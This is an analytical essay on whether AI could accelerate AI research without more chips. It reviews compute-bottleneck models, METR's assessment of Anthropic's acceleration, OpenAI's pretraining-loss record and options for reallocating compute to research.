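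Nobody knows how far labs could save compute by running smaller experiments. Commenters on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* discuss a possible hard limit, a point past which an experiment a tenth of the size would teach a tenth as much, so ten small experiments would teach no more than one large one. One commenter finds such a limit a bit implausible, and another sees no reason to rule it out.

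#### Better choice of experiments

Most experiments fail or show very little, so a lab could learn more from the same chips by choosing better experiments. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers thought that plentiful AI labour could remove subtle bugs, stop unpromising runs early and improve the design of experiments. They guessed that overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were. They also expected that the time needed to run experiments would remain a constraint.

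Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median estimate was that it would be six times as fast. If software progress on fixed chips sped up by that much, a lab could make three years of overall progress in one without a larger workforce. In the standard formula, L is a number of identical workers, so the formula doesn't account for better judgement, which makes every experiment more useful.

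The survey had very few respondents, and they were guessing about a lab that has never existed. Still, there is some direct evidence that AI can help with these choices. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems are better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. How far this can go is less clear, because researchers develop judgement partly by seeing how experiments turn out, and AI systems would have to learn it from the same limited supply of experiments.

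#### Cheaper runs

If a lab's software becomes twice as efficient, its chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs to the formula double, so Y doubles too, whatever the value of ρ. Davidson thinks this defeats the original objection, because the argument for a ceiling assumed a fixed supply of experiments.

His reply works if experiments on models of a given capability remain useful. But a lab usually wants to learn how to improve its newest model, and it uses efficiency gains to make that model more capable. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better software makes research compute and training compute more productive by the same proportion, so the lab can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

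For a time, a lab could avoid running short of compute for experiments by keeping its leading model at the same capability and steadily reducing the compute needed to train it. It could then run more experiments and more AI researchers, but the researchers would not improve until the lab trained a more capable model. This also requires the compute needed per experiment to fall about as quickly as the compute needed to run an AI researcher. Many experiments depend on how efficiently models can be trained, while running an AI researcher depends on how efficiently a model can be used. If training efficiency improves more slowly, the lab will again run short of compute for experiments.

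Davidson also points to the past decade, when leading training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments anyone could run near the leading size fell considerably. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, he argues, progress in algorithms should have slowed. This is good evidence that near-frontier experiments are not the only thing that matters. However, the number of researchers was also growing, and some of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from using existing ones in larger training runs. A lab with fixed chips could not count on gains from larger runs.

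### Arguing from a smaller workforce

Davidson argues in part that economists' estimates imply a ceiling on how much AI could speed up software progress that is too low to be believable. He finds it implausible that trillions of maximally intelligent AI researchers could not speed it up even tenfold, and he has doubts about any ceiling below 30-fold.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a thought experiment to support the intuition that more and faster researchers would speed up AI progress even without more compute. It compares a real lab with an imagined one that has the same total compute but far fewer researchers and much less time to work. If the imagined lab would make much less progress, a lab with a huge number of very fast AI researchers should make correspondingly more. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that AI progress would slow dramatically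 if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

The conclusion does not follow if labour and compute are hard to substitute. At ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, cutting labour to a tenth reduces the pace to about a quarter, but multiplying labour by ten raises it only about 2.4 times, and a further hundredfold increase only doubles it. A lab could therefore depend heavily on its present staff and still gain little from a far larger staff. The thought experiment shows that labour matters now, which people on both sides accept.

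Davidson estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He thinks the exact value makes little difference early in an acceleration, when AI labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. But under his formula, a thousandfold increase in labour gives 10 times the original pace at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0. That threefold difference would matter a great deal in the first year of a surge. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10% to 40%.

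### Improvements that small tests miss

Small experiments can be misleading as well as uninformative. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other methods may look useless until models are larger. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, suggests that training models on human feedback or teaching them to reason step by step, both of which later became central to the field, would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. A lab that relied only on small tests could waste a large run on a change that fails at scale, and might never pursue one that works only at scale.

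Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. Ho notes that simply extending the trend to 10^23 calculations, roughly the size of a leading run in the researchers' data, gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times. The smallest test alone would have shown that the transformer was better, but not how much its advantage would grow with scale.

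Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from the same research that algorithms for the main training run have improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the leading size. Most of the total gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

A lab with a fixed number of chips may therefore have to test ideas at close to full scale to find the best ones, even though it has enough compute for only a few tests of that size. This is especially a problem for a lab with many AI researchers, since most of their ideas would have to wait.

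Ho points out that the evidence has large gaps. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of up to 10^18 calculations, and below 10^17 for the LSTM, so the figures for leading models are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Their experiments did not test better training data or work done after the main training run. Ho adds that AI capabilities had recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, which is hard to explain if progress comes mainly from scale.

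Better data could let a lab get around a shortage of compute. DistilBERT, a language model from 2019, kept 97% of the capability of the larger model it was trained to imitate while using about 3% of the compute. A lab could use this method, known as distillation, to run its experiments and AI researchers on much less compute. But distillation transfers abilities that a larger model already has, so it would not by itself produce a more capable leading model. Labs also build tasks for models to practise on, and Ho thinks better tasks might conceivably be enough for software-only acceleration, though he does not know how much of that improvement would also depend on scale.

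Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks and leans against a dramatic acceleration, but he gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain from software in a year. That is within Davidson's range of 10% to 40%, so their odds don't differ much, though they disagree about which arguments are most convincing.

### If only compute mattered

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model an extreme case of the compute bottleneck. Their main model uses the feedback equation from research economics but makes experiment compute the only input to research, so extra researchers, human or AI, have no effect. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out software-only acceleration, and say they chose it because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple.

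The model links compute to METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. When compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If the growth rate of a lab's research compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own projections, under which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In the model, AI then reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

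The same equation describes a lab that adds no compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year. If β is 1 and experiment compute stops growing, efficiency improves about 2.3-fold in the first year and takes two years to improve 3.5-fold. It keeps improving after that, but by a smaller percentage each year. Adding a million AI researchers would not change this result, because the model assumes that extra researchers contribute nothing.

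Their evidence does not test that assumption. They looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, in which the algorithms stay the same while training compute varies. Within each family, a given percentage increase in compute tended to produce a similar percentage increase in the time horizon, across about four orders of magnitude. This supports their view of how training compute affects a finished model, but has no bearing on whether more researchers can find better algorithms.

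The paper's appendix includes labour again, with a weight of 0.67, and sets ρ at 0. Halving compute growth then reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour could matter more than this small change suggests, because the calculation has OpenAI's human staff growing 1.6-fold a year, and AI labour could grow much faster.

If AI did all the research with a fixed stock of chips, the appendix's figures would imply a feedback strength of about 0.64, which is 0.67 multiplied by its estimate of 0.95 for r (λ/β). Because this is below 1, a surge would start and then fade. It would keep accelerating if r were above about 1.5. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research, so a surge could either fade or keep accelerating even if labour can substitute for compute fairly well.

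### When coding is no longer the slow step

AI has taken over some parts of research faster than others. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, therefore divides research labour into coding, which turns ideas into working experiments, and "research taste", which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

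In the forecasters' model, automating coding speeds up research at first because a lab can set up experiments more quickly. Once coding is fast enough, chips become the constraint, and further coding improvements help less and less. The forecasters are very unsure how far away that point is. Their 90% range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2 to about 200 times.

Once coding is automated, acceleration depends mainly on research taste. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so research can speed up even if the number of experiments stays the same. In the fastest simulations, AI's taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without extra compute. In others, the acceleration fades and the lab needs more compute to reach superintelligence, which the forecasters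 define as AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive work.

With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that a lab goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance that it does so in under three years. His own forecast raises these to 30% and 60%. One reason is that a lab with abundant AI labour could shift towards research that needs less compute, a shift the model leaves out. Another is that AI might speed up hardware production, though this would not help a lab confined to the chips it has. The model also lets a lab's compute grow, so none of these figures is the probability of a surge on fixed chips.

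Dividing labour this way clarifies Davidson's disagreement with the sceptics. A lab could soon run short of chips for experiments if AI mostly supplies faster programmers, but the same chips could support a much longer surge if AI also becomes much better than people at deciding what to test. However, many of the model's settings are guesses, including how quickly AI improves at choosing experiments.

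All these models also have to account for how a lab divides its chips between running AI researchers and running experiments. Tadepalli notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves the division to later work. A lab that adds AI researchers on fixed hardware has to take chips from another use, and if it takes them from experiments, it reduces an input that is already scarce.

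### What would settle the question

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They think the crucial unknown is whether experiments have to grow in proportion to leading training runs. The limited data available suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if they do, but it remains possible if AI researchers can keep learning from relatively smaller experiments.

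Outside researchers cannot directly observe whether experiments would run short of compute. Cunningham and colleagues want labs to publish how much compute they use for experiments in each area of research, and how that changes over time. They found no public data on how much labs spend on running AI systems for research. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate relies on shaky data and assumptions, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. A lab could, for example, give comparable research teams different amounts of compute and compare how quickly they make progress.

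## What the record inside AI companies shows

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures how much AI speeds up a lab's research when its supply of chips is fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI released much evidence about their own pace of research during 2026, but most of it comes from a period when both companies were adding chips quickly. It can therefore show that research accelerated, but not that it would have accelerated on the chips they already had.

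### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. Anthropic invited METR to examine its data and interview its staff while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

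The assessment lasted eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. It occupied the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees, who interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. According to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw measurements from each stage of training, the compute used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

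Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions. But much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and METR reports that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

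METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have clear answers, about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) cautions that it is unclear how far the finding extends to more complex work.

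The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

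The acceleration looks smaller when only released models are counted. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less cautious in the private version of the same report, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a figure above 2 plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

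The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

#### Other readings of the trend

Some critics accept that Anthropic sped up but doubt that AI research assistance explains it. The writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, so its acceleration in late 2025 might be the same improvement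 arriving later.

Another commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, plus a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. On that reading, part of the gain was a single step that a lab could not repeat every few months.

METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain. METR based the judgement partly on redacted evidence, so the critics cannot tell whether it answers their objections.

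#### What METR found about compute

METR is confident that the simplest alternative explanation, faster growth in the compute Anthropic used to train its models, does not account for the acceleration. But labs also use compute to test ideas and to run AI systems that do research, and more compute for these uses could have contributed to the acceleration without appearing in the training figures.

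METR also saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. The finding suggests that the acceleration could continue, but it doesn't show that existing compute would be enough. Anthropic has very large deliveries of chips on the way, and its experiments may avoid a shortage only because of those new chips.

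### How much faster the researchers became

If AI doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) gives the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and read only the public report, with Anthropic's redactions.

If growth in training compute stays the same, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally to software progress:

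software progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Improvements also get harder to find as the lab works through them faster, so Cotra guesses that keeping up the new pace now takes about ten times the labour. Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models.

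A tenfold gain in this sense is worth more than a tenfold increase in staff. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes in the outside world, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring more people, however many.

*My picture of the present in AI* follows the same steps in the other direction, starting with engineers who work 1.6 times as fast and arriving at overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain shrinks because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

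Cotra's answer depends on how much experiment compute Anthropic added, so outsiders cannot work out how productive the researchers became without knowing that amount. If the company had increased experiment compute by the same factor as labour, a two- to threefold gain in labour would have been enough, instead of a four- to ninefold gain.

### How much of the gain needed more chips

Karthik Tadepalli (2026) challenges METR's 80% figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, arguing that a lab whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy or free up more compute to test them. Some of the gain that METR credits to AI would then have come from the extra compute.

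He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A lab should keep adding compute until the progress from one more unit is no longer worth its cost. Under this formula, the progress from one more unit is proportional to (labour ÷ compute)^0.55. If every unit costs the same and progress keeps the same value, the lab does best by holding the ratio of labour to compute constant. When AI makes labour K times as productive, the lab should therefore use K times as much research compute. Progress rises by:

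K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Measured in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum, labour supplies 55% of this gain and compute supplies 45%. Tadepalli applies that split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI:

- AI's direct effect on labour: 0.80 × 0.55 = 44%
- extra research compute: 0.80 × 0.45 = 36%
- other causes: the remaining 20%

These are the shares reported in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

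If AI makes a lab's labour ten times as productive but the lab cannot add chips, its software progress becomes only about 3.5 times as fast. It would become ten times as fast if the lab also had ten times the research compute.

#### If compute gets more expensive

Tadepalli concedes that the cost of compute is probably not constant. To get more, a lab has to buy chips or divert them from training and customers, and the most convenient sources run out first. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term deals, which also suggests that extra compute costs more.

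The formula can allow for this if we assume that the cost of one more unit of compute rises by a fixed factor each time the lab doubles the amount it uses. With a steeper rise, the lab adds less compute and more of the gain comes from AI alone.

| Rise in the cost of one more unit with each doubling | Research compute the lab uses if labour becomes 10 times as productive | AI's share of the acceleration | Extra compute's share |
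|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times as much | 44% | 36% |
| 1.5-fold | 3.1 times | 57% | 23% |
| 2.5-fold | 2.0 times | 64% | 16% |
| 4-fold | 1.6 times | 68% | 12% |
| No more available at any price | The same amount | 80% | 0% |

Barlark reports Tadepalli's conclusion that AI reaches an 80% share only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. The formula also gives 80%, as AI's share of the gain from AI and compute combined. The table attributes 20% of the acceleration to other causes, so AI's share of the whole acceleration is 64%.

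Anthropic's costs almost certainly rise, though nobody outside the company knows how steeply, so 44% is probably too low for AI's share under this formula. But the formula also assumes that labour can replace compute fairly easily (a σ of 1). If substitution is harder, extra compute matters more, and Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would then stay below 75% even if the cost rose fourfold with each doubling.

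#### Did Anthropic add the compute?

Tadepalli's argument shows what a lab should do, but Anthropic may not have done it, perhaps because it could not move chips to research quickly enough. He answers that AI would deserve 80% of the credit only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. He adds that he would be "shocked" if leading labs were not constantly reconsidering how they use their compute.

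METR's figure would also hold if labour had a much larger weight in the formula, such as 90%. Tadepalli finds a weight that large implausible because Epoch AI estimates that labs spend less on staff than on research compute. If labs spend on each input roughly in proportion to what it contributes, labour's weight should be below 55%.

Comments from Anthropic staff fit his account. One researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". These comments show that researchers were running more experiments and wanted more compute for them, but not how much more compute they received.

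METR and Tadepalli may be answering different questions. If the extra compute became useful only because AI had produced so many ideas to test, METR could reasonably credit the compute's effects to AI when explaining why Anthropic sped up. Tadepalli's division is more useful for a lab limited to its existing chips, because that lab would get only AI's direct contribution. If AI's direct share was 44%, a pace that doubled would have risen to only about 1.4 times its old level without the additional research compute.

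Even the 1.4 figure includes the effect of some growth in compute. The earlier pace that METR used as its baseline came from a company whose compute was already growing. The calculation removes only the growth beyond that earlier trend, so a lab that added no chips would have done worse.

The dispute also matters for judging whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. As Cotra summarises the policy, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI automation rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. She thinks the company has already met both conditions. If extra research compute supplied a third of the gain, the second condition is harder to judge.

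### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On November 22, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper contains the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training.

The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss, on text the model has not seen before, here taken from OpenAI's own code. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and its loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the piece that actually comes next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70. If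 these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and the model at 0.76 among 2.1.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to OpenAI's next range would take about five or six months at the new rate, compared with roughly three years at the old one.

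Progress was uneven during the slow period. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls in all the years before the break. OpenAI's models therefore seem to have gained little on this measure between GPT-4 and early 2026, which makes the later improvement look more dramatic.

gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used that research and the computing power it had already built up to train several larger models in quick succession. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

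If gw is right, OpenAI had found a way to progress faster partly with chips it already controlled. But this would have been a one-time gain from a backlog, and human researchers could have produced it without much help from AI.

OpenAI's stock of chips was growing over the period of this record, and a lower loss can come from a larger training run as well as from a better algorithm. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it. If so, a lab on fixed hardware could achieve more of the recorded improvement than it first appears. To test this, outsiders would need to know each model's training compute so that they could compare models trained with the same amount.

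Pretraining loss also leaves out a large part of what labs do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He noted that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A lab could make great progress in that stage without any change in its pretraining loss.

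METR found that OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend, while two broader measures of capability, ECI and MCI, did not. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore doesn't mean that the models' capabilities improved seven times as fast.

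### Anthropic's measurements of its own work

*When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, gives more direct evidence of AI's day-to-day contribution. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

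Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much the increase in code output raised research output. He finds that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

In a March 2026 poll about Mythos Preview, 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams reported a median fourfold gain in productivity. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and METR (2026) pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

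Greenblatt was also sceptical. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he takes a fourfold gain to mean that AI is as useful as having employees do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, which he considers very unlikely. He had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's later estimate.

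None of these figures holds compute fixed. They describe people using more and more AI on chips Anthropic had to provide, and they do not measure how many experiments those people could run.

In one test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The training job stays the same, so the speedup comes from better code rather than a larger training run. If a lab could speed up its own experiments this much, it could run many more of them on the same chips.

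However, a lab probably could not get close to a 52-fold speed-up, because labs have already put a great deal of work into the code for their most expensive runs and much of the easy improvement is gone. The 52-fold figure also leaves out the compute Claude used on test runs to find the speed-up.

Anthropic has some evidence that AI is getting better at deciding what to try next, which would also help a lab short of compute. It showed Claude the work from 129 research sessions, up to the point where a person had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion or the person's choice was better. The best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time.

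These results show that Claude improved over five months at a skill that could reduce the number of experiments needed. They do not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the human could have done better. An AI judge might also favour suggestions that resemble what it would suggest itself, and Anthropic did not run the alternative steps to see where they led.

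### Counting the cost of experiments

METR has proposed a measure that directly includes the cost of compute. An AI agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and a human would make equal progress on a problem. The agent would make more progress than the human only below that budget.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had brought the time down to about 86 seconds by March 2026, so the remaining improvements were hard to find. Two prolific contributors told METR that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

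METR then gave AI agents continuous access to four servers of Nvidia H100 chips and had them search for improvements over six long runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR retested their results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of their changes. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At the human rate of $2,500 per 1% improvement, the highest corresponds to an improvement of only about 1.2%.

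This is the only evidence here in which the hardware available to the AI researchers stayed fixed, and it shows much less progress than the company figures do. It may not apply directly to a leading lab, however. The agents worked alone, while Anthropic's researchers work with Claude and choose its direction. Stronger models have also come out since. And the comparison understates what the human researchers cost, because it counts only their labour but includes the cost of experiments for the agents.

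In METR's accounts, experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so even if the AI labour had been free, the same work would have cost only 10% to 30% less. METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully and that a better setup would cut the cost considerably, but it doubts that this would increase the largest speed-up the agents could find.

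## How much compute a lab could redirect to research

Since experiments can cost far more than AI labour, a lab with plenty of AI researchers would want more chips to test their ideas. It could get them without signing a new contract by reassigning chips that serve customers, moving chips between research projects, or waiting for chips it has already ordered.

Waiting for new chips gains the most for a lab growing as fast as Anthropic. About ten weeks of deliveries could give its researchers as many extra chips as cutting off every customer would.

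### Taking chips from customers

Anthropic already uses most of its compute for research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. That share is an estimate of spending, which may not exactly match how the chips are divided.

Suppose serving takes 30%. Out of every 100 units of compute, research then has 70. If the lab cuts off all its customers, research has 100, or 1.43 times as much. Under the Greenblatt formula, which gives research compute an exponent of 0.45, the pace of research rises by:

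(100 ÷ 70)^0.45 ≈ 1.17

Moving every chip from customers to research would give research 1.43 times the compute and make it about 17% faster. The gain is larger if labour is a poor substitute for experiments. With ρ at −0.4, equal weights and a thousand times today's labour, the same chips would speed up research by about 40%. But under either formula, 1.43 times the compute cannot produce more than 1.43 times the progress, so the extra chips could not start a surge by themselves.

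A lab that devotes more of its compute to customers has more to redirect. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to serving customers. Redirecting all of that compute would have multiplied research compute by 1.66 and sped up research by about 26%.

Diverting compute from serving to research now also means giving up much more revenue. If serving made up 30% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026, each dollar of serving compute brought in about $6 of revenue, based on the totals EconoTimes took from the filing. The equivalent figure for 2025 was about $1.70, based on the $4.5 billion revenue projection Epoch AI took from press reports.

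Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the company served no customers for a quarter, it would lose about $17 billion in revenue and gain a little over two weeks of extra research progress. A lab would probably start with its least profitable users, such as people on free plans, so a small diversion of compute would cost proportionately less.

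Customers would notice a complete shutdown at once, and many could leave. A smaller diversion would be easier to hide. If a lab moved half its serving compute to research, the research would go about 9% faster, and customers would see slower replies or tighter usage limits. They might blame an ordinary compute shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even with record investment.

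A lab also cannot redirect all the compute that serves its models, because cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run some of those models in their own data centres and sell access to them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting this capacity would increase Anthropic's total compute by roughly 25%, and OpenAI's by a similar amount. OpenAI shares in the revenue from such services but does not control the chips.

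Serving customers can also help research, because labs train on some of the resulting conversations. A lab that cut off its customers would lose that data. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) treats compute that serves customers and produces training data as part of capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more capable.

### Moving chips within research

Anthropic published a snapshot of how it uses its research compute on September 17, 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for leading AI companies to slow down together. Anthropic wanted to show how outsiders could track the pace of development.

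Safety work used about 6% of research compute and AI-driven research about 12% in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That week may be unrepresentative, especially if a large training run started or finished during it.

#### Safety research

If Anthropic moved all of its safety compute to other research, that research would have 100 units of compute instead of 94 and would go about 3% faster under the Greenblatt formula. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training leading models, so its 6% share of compute understates its share of the company's effort. A lab could therefore give up a good deal of safety work and gain little compute for other research.

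#### AI researchers and experiments

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured how much research AI was doing. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 542 entries, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation.

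The grades use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. As of August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. Claude models did the grading, so an error they share could affect the whole result.

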